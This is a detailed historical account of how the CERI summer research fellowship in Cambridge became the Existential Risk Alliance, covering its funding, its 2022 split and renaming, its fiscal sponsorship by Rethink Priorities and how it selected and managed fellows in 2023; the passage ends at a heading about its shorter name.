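# How the CERI Fellowship became ERA, the Existential Risk Alliance

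## CERI before the split, 2021 to 2022

Nandini Shiralkar, then a first-year engineering student, started the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) at the University of Cambridge in April 2021. Its main programme was the CERI Fellowship, which paid students and people early in their careers to spend the summer researching threats to humanity's survival. In December 2022 the organisers moved the fellowship into a new nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), and CERI continued as a student group.

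An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would meet this definition only if civilisation never recovered. The usual candidates are pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. In Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023), Shiralkar argued that people who think about global risks tend to leave out the unlikely cases that threaten all of humanity, and that even a small chance of such a case is reason enough for somebody to work on it.

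Field-building is work that brings people, skills and institutions into a research field. The case for it assumes that a young field is short of people, and that training one good researcher may therefore lead to decades of work. CERI reasoned this way in its call for applications for 2022. It hoped that creating openings for aspiring researchers would increase the number of people with the motivation, skills, knowledge, contacts and career options to reduce existential risk. In *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence*, Nandini Shiralkar (2023) likewise described growing the field as the organisation's mission since 2021.

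A paid research fellowship gives the fellow a stipend for a fixed number of weeks to work on a single project, with advice from a mentor, who is an outside researcher. It resembles an internship, except that the fellow often brings the research question. It is also a trial for both sides. CERI's *AI Safety Overview*, written for applicants interested in AI, recommended the programme as a way to test personal fit for research. On that view, the money is well spent even if a fellow learns over the summer that research does not suit them.

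### Founding and projects

Shiralkar wanted to improve how junior researchers enter the field and to open that route to students and young professionals around the world, according to *Nandini Shiralkar*, from Cambridge's Department of Engineering. CERI was one of several groups with confusingly similar names. Besides the fellowship, its student leaders soon ran regular seminar programmes and an online introductory course that anyone could join, Trinity College Cambridge reported in *Engineering student Nandini Shiralkar wins VC's Social Impact Award 2022*.

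The best documented of these side projects is the Existential Risks Introductory Course. Nandini Shiralkar and Callum McDougall set out its syllabus in *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* (2022), after CERI had run it once, in the first quarter of 2022. Participants read for eight weeks and met a facilitator for 90 minutes each week. McDougall designed most of the curriculum. It opened with *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity may be living through a uniquely dangerous period. The next weeks covered natural risks, nuclear war and climate change, then engineered pandemics, then AI systems whose goals diverge from those of their makers. Later sessions covered permanent dystopias, risks that nobody has yet thought of, forecasting, and rival ways of framing the subject. The last week was about careers, the field-building part of the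 course.

Shiralkar and McDougall presented the course as an introduction without explicit ties to any particular philosophy. They hoped to reach people who would not be attracted by the label of effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and much of CERI's support came from it. A reader objected in the comments that nearly everything on the syllabus, except a little under half of week seven, was EA or longtermist in outlook. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most. She asked whether CERI meant to be even-handed or to recruit.

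The reading list supports her point. Chapters of Ord's book, or notes on them, are core reading in five of the eight weeks, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom appears in four. Shiralkar replied that in practice the team had never aimed to be independent of EA, only to focus on one area that many people in EA care about, and that the post could have put this better. McDougall conceded that the course leaned too much on Ord and Bostrom and asked for other readings.

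In the December 2022 post announcing the spin-off, ERA named HackX as an example of how CERI would engage with the local community from then on. ERA did not describe the project, which may have been only a plan at that point, since the remark was about CERI's future.

The same post is the main evidence on who did the work. Students alone ran the introductory course, while the fellowship was run by both students and full-time community builders, people whose main occupation is recruiting and supporting others in a movement or field. ERA did not say how many people were in either group or name the community builders' employer.

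### The 2021 and 2022 fellowships

In July 2021, three months after founding CERI, Shiralkar welcomed ten students from seven countries to its first fellowship, according to Trinity College Cambridge. They worked on pandemics, climate change, nuclear security and artificial intelligence. The programme was virtual and took place during the Covid-19 pandemic.

A second record confirms the size of the cohort. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) reports on grants from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the effective altruism community. It lists $50,450 to pay ten fellows for an eight-week programme, or about $5,000 each if all of it went to the fellows. Buck Shlegeris thought that the programme had gone well, "based on survey data and my rough sense of the fellows". He gave no figures and had evaluated the grant himself, so this is mild evidence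 at best, but it is one of the few opinions on the first cohort from somebody outside CERI.

The 2022 programme was much bigger. It ran in person in Cambridge for ten weeks, from July to September. CERI offered each fellow a stipend of £5,600 (about $7,400), free accommodation at a Cambridge college, food, all travel expenses and a desk in a city-centre office. It planned weekly meetings with a mentor, optional group projects, and trips to Oxford and London. Anyone could apply, though CERI particularly encouraged undergraduates. It said it would judge candidates on their ability to contribute to the research community and their motivation to reduce existential risk. It hoped to take 20 to 30 fellows.

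About 650 people applied for 24 places, or roughly 27 applicants per place. A reader quoted these figures in a comment under ERA's announcement, taking them from a survey published in September 2022 of fellows at CERI and two similar summer programmes. People who helped run each programme supplied its details for the survey, so the count is in effect CERI's own. The 24 places also fit Shiralkar's July 2023 statement that the fellowship would have supported over 60 people by the end of that summer, since cohorts of 10, 24 and 31 add up to 65.

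According to ERA, more than 60% of the 2022 fellows, or at least 15 of the 24, were undergraduates. This share matters for a programme meant to bring new people into a field, because undergraduates have most of their career choices ahead of them. It also helps explain why the application consisted mainly of essay-style questions, followed by a short interview for those who got through.

The reader who quoted the 650 applications thought the essays were wasteful. The reader argued that if a fifth of the applicants, about 130 people, spent an hour writing, learned nothing and received no feedback, a 20-minute form would have saved them about 87 hours in total. Another commenter, who had been through the process, replied that having to write a proposal for a vague idea was valuable in itself, though he acknowledged that he might be biased. ERA agreed with him, writing that the team had weighed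 short forms against long ones and chosen questions that would also help applicants explore the field. It added that several applicants had said they learned something. Both positions rest on anecdote, and the reader's estimates of the hours are guesses.

The fellows presented their work at a symposium on 5 September 2022. CERI sorted the talks into AI risk (technical and governance), biological risk, nuclear risk, extreme climate change, and a group for miscellaneous and "meta" questions about existential risk as a whole. Alexander Davies studied surprising ways neural networks generalise from their training. Sarah Weiler drew up an overview of the nuclear risk field. Gideon Futerman looked at how research on solar radiation management (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) relates to global catastrophic risk. CERI kept some talks offline, partly because of information hazards (knowledge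 that could do harm if it spread).

In one of the biological projects, Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney spent the summer examining whether the existing guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA was adequate. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the university, explained in *CERI Fellows 2022* that making DNA to order has become faster and cheaper, and that small benchtop machines may spread the ability further. This speeds up vaccine development, but it could also let somebody rebuild an eliminated pathogen such as smallpox. Several of CSER's researchers and affiliates served as mentors that summer, which linked the student project to the university's established research on the subject.

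CERI paid mentors £40 an hour, so a mentor who worked one hour a week would have earned £400 over the ten weeks. The *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship* describes how CERI planned to match mentors with fellows. Researchers who filled it in would receive a list of fellows with similar interests and could say which ones they wished to advise. CERI would then help set up the relationship, and might also group fellows into teams. Some fellows had two mentors, and Jim Buhler, who studied cooperation and conflict between AI systems, had three.

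CERI stated in a footnote to the list of talks that its theory of change, or how it expected its work to achieve its goals, had more to do with training fellows for later careers than with what they produced over the summer. This is an explicit field-building aim, so it would be a mistake to judge the programme by its papers. Its success is slow to measure because the relevant evidence is what the 2022 fellows do years later, compared with what they would have done anyway.

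### Money and legal home

Daniel and colleagues listed EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, as the recipient of the $50,450 grant for the first CERI fellowship. They dated the decisions in that round to between May and August 2021 and the payout to 8 November, by which time an eight-week programme that began in July would have ended. CERI therefore relied on another organisation to receive its grant in its first year, which is ordinary for a student project a few months old.

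In March 2022 a much larger funder, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), recommended $509,543 for the summer programme and named CERI itself as the recipient. The grant listing does not establish that CERI was a separate legal entity, and it is unclear who held the money and signed the contracts that year. Open Philanthropy had invited applications for outreach projects that would enlarge the community of people motivated to improve the long-term future, so it was funding research as a way to build the field.

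The grant was about ten times the size of the first one, for a cohort less than two and a half times as large. The move from a virtual to a residential programme accounts for part of the increase. Twenty-four stipends at CERI's exchange rate come to about $178,000, roughly a third of the total. The rest had to cover rooms, food, travel, office space, mentors and staff.

*Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists nearly $750,000 in Open Philanthropy funding for CERI as of July 2022. This is about $240,000 more than Open Philanthropy's own record for the same period. Adding the EA Infrastructure Fund's grant would not account for the difference, and that grant came from a different funder.

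By December 2023, the EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance* page had raised the total to about $1,750,000, citing one grant from 2022 and one from 2023. Open Philanthropy first listed the 2023 grant at $1,014,116, which leaves about $736,000 for 2022. That matches the earlier figure of "nearly $750,000", which was therefore probably based on a single 2022 grant of that size. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* now gives the 2023 grant as $822,620 and notes that the amount was updated in April 2025. If Open Philanthropy also lowered the published amount of the 2022 grant at some point, that would explain the discrepancy.

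No source confirms such a revision, and a second grant in 2022 would explain the numbers equally well. But when Open Philanthropy later gave CERI about $50,000 for student group expenses, the only earlier support it mentioned was from March 2022. A revision therefore seems more likely, and $509,543 is the safer figure to use.

### One student project, several kinds of work

When the 2022 fellowship ended, CERI did not open applications for the next one. In September it told prospective fellows that it was evaluating its impact and considering its long-term strategy, and pointed them in the meantime to the introductory course and EA Cambridge's seminars.

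Three months later, ERA said CERI had become a "meta organisation", an umbrella for many projects, some run entirely by students and others by students and full-time staff. ERA presented this as growth, but the projects had come to need very different things. The introductory course could run online with a reading list and facilitators who, as Shiralkar and McDougall assured volunteers, did not have to be experts. The fellowship needed college rooms for ten weeks, a payroll for fellows and mentors, people to read 650 sets of essays, and someone to account to a funder for half a million dollars.

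## The December 2022 split and the reasons given for the new name

On 13 December 2022, Shiralkar announced the division of CERI into two organisations and a new name for the fellowship. Neither change required the other, since CERI could have renamed the fellowship and kept it, or a separate organisation could have continued to run it as the CERI Fellowship. Almost all of the reasons Shiralkar gave were for the new name rather than the split.

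### What moved and what stayed

The fellowship moved to ERA. CERI would, in ERA's words, "refocus to be a University of Cambridge student group", and would work with the local community through projects such as HackX. Shiralkar did not say who would take over the introductory course. It would presumably have fitted better with CERI, because students ran it.

Much of the post was about recruitment. ERA wanted "focus area leads" for subjects such as AI safety and biosecurity, and it invited people to express interest in jobs it had not yet advertised. CERI already had such leads in 2022, who helped mark applications and matched fellows with mentors. ERA also posted forms for prospective mentors and fellows, and expected to open applications in late January or early February.

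The new programme would be much like the old one, except that it would last eight weeks instead of ten and fellows could explore ideas for new ventures instead of doing research. Shiralkar gave no reason for cutting the two weeks.

She called ERA a "non-profit project" and did not name a legal entity behind it. ERA spent 2023 under the legal umbrella of an established nonprofit.

### The case for a separate organisation

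Shiralkar justified the new structure by saying that setting up ERA would allow the team to "optimise our programming and support ecosystem" for the fellowship. In other words, an organisation with a single main programme could run it better and give its fellows better support. She added that ERA's community building would be evidence-based, both to improve the existing fellowship and to find new approaches.

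This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A dedicated team inside CERI could have pursued the same aims, and Shiralkar did not say what CERI's structure had prevented. CERI had already rebuilt the fellowship once. Shiralkar wrote in an EA Forum comment that before the summer of 2022 CERI's team grew from six to twelve and developed "a completely different model" for the programme.

The same comment partly supports her case. CERI had considered recruiting fellows in the autumn, when many students apply for prestigious finance internships. It could not do so in time for 2022 because the team first had to hire people, review the previous summer, think through its aims in each subject and write the application form. A team with fewer other duties might have got further, although ERA's first timetable was still far from autumn recruitment.

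Shiralkar did not mention money, employment law or the university's rules for student societies, though the fellowship's size might suggest them as reasons for the split.

### The reasons for the name

Shiralkar's first reason for the new name was that the "naming situation with the -ERIs is just very confusing", and she listed the five she knew of: her own CERI, SERI, CHERI, BERI and LERI. SERI was the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a collaboration between Stanford staff and students that began in May 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. CHERI was the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CH is the country code for Switzerland), and BERI was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. She did not say what LERI stood for, but the L was presumably also for a place.

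There is good evidence that the problem was real. SERI, CHERI and CERI each ran a paid research fellowship on existential risk in the summer of 2022, and CHERI and CERI, whose acronyms differ by one letter, both started theirs on 4 July. Funding between the groups added to the confusion. In March 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 to BERI to pay the stipends of SERI's summer fellows, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, so an organisation named after Berkeley was paying students in a programme named after Stanford. CERI and SERI had "Risks" in their names, while BERI and CHERI had "Risk", and Open Philanthropy listed its 2022 grant to CERI under the singular. A commenter on the announcement grouped the three programmes as "CERI/CHERI/SERI" when asking whether rejected applicants received feedback.

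The fellowship was the right part of CERI to rename, because applicants were likely to confuse it with the programmes at SERI and CHERI. The student group kept the old name, so the change did not reduce the number of organisations with names ending in -ERI.

Shiralkar's next reason was that a rebrand could reach "a different subset of our target demographic". She did not say which subset, or why the old name had not reached it. CERI had reasoned in a loosely similar way four months earlier, when Shiralkar and McDougall guessed that leaving the effective altruism label off their introductory course might bring in different people. The CERI Fellowship, however, had no such label in its name to remove.

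The new name also kept the term "existential risk". Commenting on the course post, Vaidehi Agarwalla had suggested that if CERI wanted people from outside effective altruism, it should choose a title that made sense to someone who did not know what an existential risk was. McDougall replied that the team had considered this, but he thought it better to keep the term because CERI would be the main channel for advertising the course, already had the term in its name and defined it in much of its publicity. That argument was weaker for an organisation choosing a name from scratch, but ERA still used the term, although people who see the acronym first will not see it immediately.

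Applications did not rise after the change. About 650 people had applied in 2022, and Trinity College Cambridge put the number for 2023 at more than 600. This is weak evidence against Shiralkar's prediction, because she had expected a change in who applied, not in how many. Testing it would require comparing the applicants from each year.

Shiralkar also described ERA as "fairly short/catchy", with "very positive connotations", and used the pun in a heading, "Time for a new ERA!" The name is easier to pronounce than CERI. The EA Forum's old entry on CERI included a pronunciation guide because the acronym has a hard C and rhymes with "merry". But an ordinary English word is harder to find with a search engine, a drawback Shiralkar did not discuss.

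### Giving up "Cambridge"

Less than an hour after the post went up, a reader named Chris Leong objected to the new name. He would have kept "Cambridge" for the prestige, which he thought mattered more than avoiding some confusion between names. In his experience, people in effective altruism tend to underrate prestige. He also said he hoped the new name and structure would work out.

Leong did not say who would be impressed, but the point clearly makes sense for a programme aimed at people early in their careers, since employers who have never heard of ERA will know of Cambridge.

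Shiralkar replied the next day with a reason she had left out of the post. She said the name ERA gave the team more flexibility over the programme's future, for instance if they came to think that a similar programme in another location could be valuable, and that this suited their long-term vision for the organisation. She accepted that losing "Cambridge" was a drawback but said the upsides outweighed it. She added that the 2023 programme would still be called the ERA Cambridge Fellowship.

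That compromise answers much of the objection. It took the city's name off the organisation but left it on the programme, so fellows could still write "Cambridge" on their CVs and ERA could still open a second programme elsewhere under another name. Leong's choice between prestige and clarity was also less stark than he made it sound, because the confusion came from the acronyms, and "ERA Cambridge Fellowship" keeps the city without resembling CHERI or SERI. Others soon picked up the longer name, including Trinity College Cambridge in its article on the 2023 fellows. However, the compromise did not help ERA's standing when the organisation dealt with people under its own name alone.

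The new name gave ERA the option of running programmes elsewhere later. ERA had no second location to announce in December 2022, and its first summer programme took place in Cambridge. The history of CHERI, the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, suggests that such an option can be useful. By 2024 CHERI had changed its name to Pivotal Research, and it held that summer's fellowship in London, where a name that referred to Switzerland would have needed explaining.

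### CERI after the split

CERI continued after losing its flagship programme. In December 2023, a year after the announcement, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £39,270 (about $50,000) for CERI's student group expenses. The amount fell to £24,551 (about $31,000) in September 2025, according to *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative*, a grant page from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for much of what Open Philanthropy recommends. Neither funder explained the reduction.

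Even the smaller sum is a substantial budget for a student society, but Open Philanthropy's grant for ERA's 2023 programme, at its revised value of £661,720, was about 27 times as large.

Open Philanthropy presented both grants as following the one it made in March 2022. In its description of the ERA grant, it said the earlier grant had supported "the previous iteration of this fellowship (under a different name)", which makes ERA the more direct successor to that fellowship. But Open Philanthropy clearly still regarded CERI as an existing organisation that it had funded before.

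CERI was still active on 20 March 2025, when it hosted a free lunchtime talk in central Cambridge with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk about study and career options in existential risk. Cambridge Festival's *Exploring Careers in Existential Risk* listed the intended audience as adults and young people aged 12 to 18. The talk was also field-building, at an earlier stage than the fellowship, and it matched the local role that Shiralkar had described for CERI in 2022.

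### Rival accounts of where ERA came from

Shiralkar and others have described the link between CERI and ERA in several ways that cannot all be right. The December 2022 announcement described the fellowship as "a spin-off" from CERI. In July 2023 Shiralkar wrote that "ERA, previously known as CERI, was established in 2021", which would make them one organisation that changed its name. Later that year, Trinity College Cambridge wrote that she had devised the ERA programme "based on" the CERI fellowship, which suggests a new programme modelled on an old one. ERA says on its current website that she founded ERA itself in 2021 while studying engineering, and her biography there does not mention CERI.

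The account from July 2023 cannot be literally true, because CERI continued to receive grants and hold events under its old name. Shiralkar's forum profile also lists her as the founder of ERA and of CERI in separate entries. The phrase "previously known as" is accurate for the fellowship, and her announcement had said that the ERA Fellowship "was previously called the CERI Fellowship". Seven months later she described the whole organisation in the same way.

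Trinity's wording, by contrast, overstates the break. Although the fellowship went from ten weeks to eight, it kept its founder, main funder, city and basic format, and Open Philanthropy treated the 2022 and 2023 programmes as two rounds of the same thing.

The founding date on ERA's website, 2021, is correct only for the fellowship. Shiralkar started the fellowship that year, and other records agree with ERA's statement that it has run every summer since. But the organisation behind it in 2021 was CERI, and Shiralkar presented ERA as a new organisation in December 2022.

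The EA Forum's reference entry comes closer, describing ERA as "formerly the research fellowship side of" CERI. Its editors adapted the existing entry on CERI, which left some oddities. They kept the old description of "a network of academics and students", which suits a student initiative better than an organisation that runs a fellowship. They also changed the funding line to name ERA instead of CERI as the recipient of everything Open Philanthropy had given since 2022.

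"Spin-off" fits the facts best, because the fellowship continued under a new organisation and its parent survived. On this reading, the fellowship dates from 2021 and ERA from December 2022. ERA's website refers to "5+ years" of building programmes and more than 200 researchers supported. If those totals go back to 2021, as the founding date suggests, they include about a year and a half of CERI's work and the 34 fellows of its first two summers.

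## How ERA was organised in its first year, 2023

ERA spent 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, a think tank that also helps new projects connected to effective altruism get started. This gave ERA a legal entity that could receive a grant and employ people, which it needed to pay its staff and fellows.

### How the sponsorship worked

In fiscal sponsorship, an established nonprofit gives a project a legal home and handles its money, employment and compliance, usually for a fee. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) covers the two most common US models. Under the comprehensive model, the project becomes a programme of the sponsor and its staff become the sponsor's employees. Under the lighter model, the project stays a separate organisation, and the sponsor only accepts donations for it and passes them on as grants. Rethink Priorities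 did not say which model it used for ERA, but its services look like those of the comprehensive model.

ERA was probably organised as follows. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant for the fellowship, and Rethink Priorities received the money and kept the accounts. Rethink Priorities also advertised ERA's vacancies, hired its staff, ran the payroll and provided the software for fellowship applications, and it could help with visas and event logistics. ERA's staff chose the fellows, advised them and decided the programme's content. The recruitment steps are well documented. The others are inferred from a general list of services that Rethink Priorities published in late 2023, and Rethink Priorities cautioned that the exact mix depended on the project.

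Rethink Priorities said that the founders of sponsored projects kept their autonomy and made the decisions, while it provided operational support and "fiduciary oversight", meaning that it checked how they used the money. Legally, however, a sponsor under the comprehensive model owns the project's assets, has the final say on spending and can change the project's direction, according to Northeastern University School of Law. The sponsor has good reason to keep this power, because it could lose its tax-exempt status if a project spent money on something that was not charitable. If ERA's agreement followed this model, Shiralkar ran the fellowship with Rethink Priorities' consent. There is no sign that the two ever disagreed about how to run it.

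The sponsorship probably began between mid-December 2022 and the start of February 2023. ERA was not among the projects that Rethink Priorities listed when it launched its sponsorship programme in September 2022. In ERA's announcement of 13 December, Shiralkar mentioned no sponsor and asked readers to send questions to her own address. On 2 February, Rethink Priorities posted *The Existential Risk Alliance is hiring multiple Cause Area Leads* (2023) and took enquiries about the jobs itself. The first explicit statement of the sponsorship came on 16 March, when ERA called itself "a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities" in its call for fellows. The two could have reached an agreement before the December announcement without mentioning it, so the earlier end of this range is less certain.

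In a later testimonial, Shiralkar called the arrangement "hugely impactful" and wrote that it had freed her team from operational work to run 34 events, meet every fellow weekly and write up what it had learned. She was writing as a client, and the sponsor published her testimonial in a post seeking new clients and again on its services page, Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*. Her account is plausible, since the programme needed someone to handle tasks such as payroll. But she did not say how much time the sponsor had saved, and fellows still complained that ERA organised its events at the last minute.

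Researchers from ERA's sponsor, Rethink Priorities, also helped with the teaching. Michael Aird led sessions on AI governance and research funding, and Ashwin Acharya gave a workshop on writing.

### The 2023 grant

In January 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £815,760 for ERA's first fellowship. In 2025 it revised the amount to £661,720, a cut of about 19%, and it does not explain why. The reason may not be specific to ERA, since the CERI student group's grant was also reduced that year. ERA may not have spent all the money, but this is a guess. ERA presumably planned its first summer around the larger sum, since the revision came more than two years after the award.

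Fellows received £4,800 for the eight weeks, equivalent to a salary of £31,200 a year. This was £600 a week, slightly more than the £560 CERI had paid in 2022. The total for 31 fellows comes to about £149,000, or 22% of the reduced grant, compared with roughly a third of the recorded grant in 2022. ERA was therefore probably spending a larger share on staff and administration.

Part of the rest went to the sponsor, Rethink Priorities, which charged projects a fee but did not publish the rate. According to Northeastern University School of Law, the fee for comprehensive sponsorship in the United States is usually 10 to 15% of donations, which would be between £66,000 and £99,000 on the reduced grant.

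### Staff, mentors and fellows

Eight people ran the programme in the summer of 2023, according to Shiralkar. She was executive director, while still a student at Trinity College, and Moritz von Knebel was associate director. A research manager looked after each of the six subjects:

- AI governance: Moritz von Knebel, in addition to his other job
- technical AI safety: Tilman Räuker
- biosecurity: Oscar Delaney
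- nuclear security: Irina Gueorguiev
- climate change: Gideon Futerman
- miscellaneous and "meta" questions: Joel Christoph

Hanna Pálya was community manager and also looked after the biosecurity fellows who came to Cambridge in person, which is why Trinity College Cambridge counted seven research managers.

Half of this team came from the previous year's intake. Delaney, Futerman and Pálya had all been CERI fellows in 2022, and von Knebel said in a comment that CERI had accepted him too. This is encouraging for a field-building programme, because former fellows stayed to train the next group. But some of the managers had been fellows only a year before the people they managed.

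Rethink Priorities offered the managers part-time work at £25 an hour, for about ten hours a week from February to June. During the fellowship, managers who came to Cambridge would work about 15 hours a week, and those who worked remotely would work five. Rethink Priorities gave minimal weight to CVs and chose candidates almost entirely on how they did in its own selection process.

Each fellow began with a research idea. A research manager helped turn it into a proposal and find a mentor, who then adjusted the scope of the project. During the summer the mentor discussed the substance of the research and commented on the results, while the research manager kept track of progress, dealt with obstacles and talked to the fellow about careers. Fellows had to submit an abstract at the end of the first week, give a presentation in the fifth, and finish the project and present it at a symposium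 in the eighth. Within that timetable they had a good deal of freedom.

The main check on all this was a weekly meeting in which the fellow and the research manager reviewed the past week's work and agreed on goals for the next. In ERA's post on research management, Räuker and Futerman report that these meetings caught unrealistic plans early. One fellow, for example, had planned to use a piece of code that turned out not to exist.

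Räuker and Futerman also estimated that each week a manager needed an hour to meet each fellow and half an hour to prepare, plus up to three more hours to read drafts, discuss ideas and chat in the office or online. With 31 fellows and seven managers, the average manager would have needed between 7 and 20 hours a week, so the 15 hours on offer in Cambridge were reasonable. Five hours would not have been enough for a remote manager with an average number of fellows, although ERA may have changed the hours or given remote managers fewer fellows.

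### Choosing the 2023 fellows

Delaney described the selection round in ERA's *Hiring Retrospective*. Applications were open for 22 days, until 5 April. Applicants sent a CV, which counted for little, and answered essay questions about their motivation, reasoning, experience and chosen subject. ERA received 631 applications from 556 people, since some applied in more than one subject. Nearly half the applications were for the two AI subjects, AI governance (167) and technical AI safety (127). Nuclear security had the fewest, at 51.

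ERA invited 80 applicants to an interview of about half an hour with the research manager for their subject, who asked everyone in that subject the same list of questions. The managers then combined the two scores, giving the application a weight of five and the interview a weight of three:

combined score = (5 × application + 3 × interview) ÷ 8

ERA's scoring formula gave the application more weight than the interview because the application was much longer. If both were marked out of ten, a candidate with 8 for the application and 6 for the interview would get 7.25, and one with the reverse would get 6.75. The formula was only a rough guide, and it ranked people only within a subject. Scores in nuclear security and AI governance were not comparable, so staff used their judgement to decide how many places each subject should have.

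Delaney argued that the interviews were worthwhile because they changed the ranking considerably. Application and interview scores were positively correlated, but not strongly, and he reasoned that if the correlation had been very strong, ERA would have had a reason to drop the interview. A commenter pointed out a statistical problem called range restriction. ERA interviewed only people with high application scores, and when one score varies little within a group, its correlation with other measures looks weaker than it would among all applicants. The interview may therefore have added less information than Delaney thought.

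The commenter is right about the statistics, but ERA only had to choose among the 80 people it interviewed, and within that group the interviews affected who was chosen. ERA did not report a comparison between interview scores and how well the fellows later did, so it is unclear whether the interviews led to better choices.

ERA had planned for about 20 fellows but accepted 31 because it thought the applications were very good. It made room by offering remote places to people it could not house, but Trinity College Cambridge reported that all 31 came to Cambridge. In a later post on the summer's events, ERA said it had brought together 24 researchers, which may be the number who attended in person. Sixteen of the 31 fellows were men and 13 were women. Ten were from the United States and nine from the United Kingdom.

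The clearest mistake was the length of the application form. ERA had asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on it, but the 17 fellows who answered a survey had spent an average of 6.8 hours, ranging from one to 20. Nine of them thought the form was slightly too long and eight thought it was about right. Because they had all won a place, they were the applicants least likely to resent the effort, and the 525 unsuccessful applicants may have spent more or less time on the form.

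The time limit was also unfair to applicants who believed it, since those who stopped after two hours were competing with people who had spent a whole weekend. The reader who had complained about the 2022 form assumed one hour per applicant when she calculated the time wasted, which was far too low if the fellows' average was typical.

ERA planned to shorten the application form slightly, be honest about how long it took, and perhaps move some questions to a second stage that fewer people would reach. It thought most of the questions were useful for picking the best candidates.

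ERA also wanted one person to mark every answer to a given question, instead of marking each application as a whole. This would make the scores more consistent, and a marker who had liked an applicant's first answer would be less likely to be generous with the next. Applications ran through Rethink Priorities on hiring software called Pinpoint, which did not allow this, so using the sponsor's systems limited ERA in a small way.

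ERA concluded that it should have been clearer about who the programme was for. Several applicants were under 18, so ERA could not easily have employed them, and it judged several others to be overqualified. It had no fixed penalty for answers over the word limit, so markers lost time deciding how to treat them. Some rejection emails went to spam because they contained so many links to other opportunities, and the recipients thought ERA had ignored them. ERA also wanted to practise the interviews beforehand and to start the whole round earlier, which would leave more time for visas and help applicants who had competing offers with short deadlines.

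Some parts of the application process went well. ERA sent out offers 16 days after the deadline and gave feedback to around 20 unsuccessful applicants who asked for it.

A fellowship place does the most good when it goes to someone who would otherwise have spent the summer on something less useful. ERA nevertheless decided not to ask applicants about their other plans, because they would then have had a reason to make those plans sound worse than they were. The worry was sensible, but the decision left ERA without information it needed to judge how much difference a place would make to each applicant.

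### The theory of change and the alumni estimate

ERA published its theory of change, written by Shiralkar, Räuker and von Knebel, on 10 August 2023, in the sixth week of the fellowship. They expected the programme to lead more people to take up careers in the field and stay in them. It would do this by recruiting promising people, improving their skills and knowledge, introducing them to experts and letting them try out research.

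The three of them listed eight assumptions behind this and rated their confidence in each. They had high confidence in four, including that there was demand for the programme and that networking leads to collaboration. They had medium confidence in three, including that a summer project helps people judge whether a research career suits them. They had low confidence only in the assumption that fellows would stay engaged with existential risk research afterwards, and explained in a footnote that "low" meant a lack of evidence more than real doubt. They left out a ninth assumption, that more and better research reduces existential risk, because they thought it was too large a debate for the post.

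ERA was therefore most confident about what happened during the summer and least confident about the later effects, which were the purpose of the programme. This is normal for a young organisation, and ERA was candid about it.

ERA estimated that roughly 80% of alumni were still doing work relevant to existential risk, including community-building and field-building, and that roughly 60% were doing direct research. It based this on "some personal contact and rough googling". The first two cohorts had 34 fellows in total, so the percentages would be about 27 and 20 people. ERA also noted that most alumni were still studying, but did not explain what a student had to do to count towards either figure.

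Even if the figures are accurate, they do not show that the fellowship led to these careers. CERI selected people partly for their motivation to reduce existential risk, and many of them would probably have continued anyway. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, such as the 49 people ERA interviewed but did not accept in 2023.

ERA also counted it as a success when a fellow learned that research did not suit them. Shiralkar, Räuker and von Knebel therefore asked whether there was a reliable way to tell genuine success from "simply rationalising all positive outcomes", but they did not propose one.

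### Professional in some ways, provisional in others

By the summer of 2023 the fellowship had a sponsor with a payroll department, structured interviews, and staff whose only job was to look after fellows. It also published its mistakes in more detail than most small charities do. Fellows were mostly satisfied in the survey after the programme, rating the knowledge they had gained 8.4 out of 10 on average and the events 7.7. Research skills scored lower, at 7.1, although the programme was meant to train researchers. Futerman and Shiralkar acknowledged that their attempts to teach research methods had been rather unsuccessful.

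The complaints were mainly about organisation. One fellow gave the events 9 for quality and 2 for how ERA had organised them. Networking events with outside researchers mostly did not happen, partly because many people were away in August. ERA had already rated limited networking a moderate risk in its theory of change.

Some fellows also thought the research managers were too junior. Räuker and Futerman connected this with a feeling that parts of the programme were less "professional" than they could have been, and mentioned urgent last-minute messages and the lack of a standard way to approach possible mentors. They doubted that more senior people would have wanted the job, and this doubt seems justified, since the job was part-time, paid £25 an hour and lasted about seven months. They also wondered whether the original title, "Cause Area Lead", had attracted different candidates than "Research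 Manager" would have.

Those short contracts made it harder to plan ahead. Rethink Priorities had told candidates that some of them might stay on after August to help evaluate the programme, which suggests that most would not. In the spring, a research manager told a prospective applicant that there was "a very good chance" of a similar fellowship the following summer. In August, a commenter offered to introduce Delaney to somebody who could help improve ERA's feedback to applicants, and he asked her to wait. He thought the fellowship would quite likely run again, but he did not know who would lead it or what form it would take.

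## The shorter name, the focus on AI and the larger staff, 2024 to 2026

The fellowship ran again in the summer of 2024, but only for research on AI. In the call for applications, which closed on 5 April, ERA introduced itself as "ERA (formerly Existential Risks Alliance)". It had dropped its full name a little over a year after adopting it. The plural "Risks" was a small mistake, since Shiralkar had announced the name as Existential Risk Alliance.

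### The shorter name

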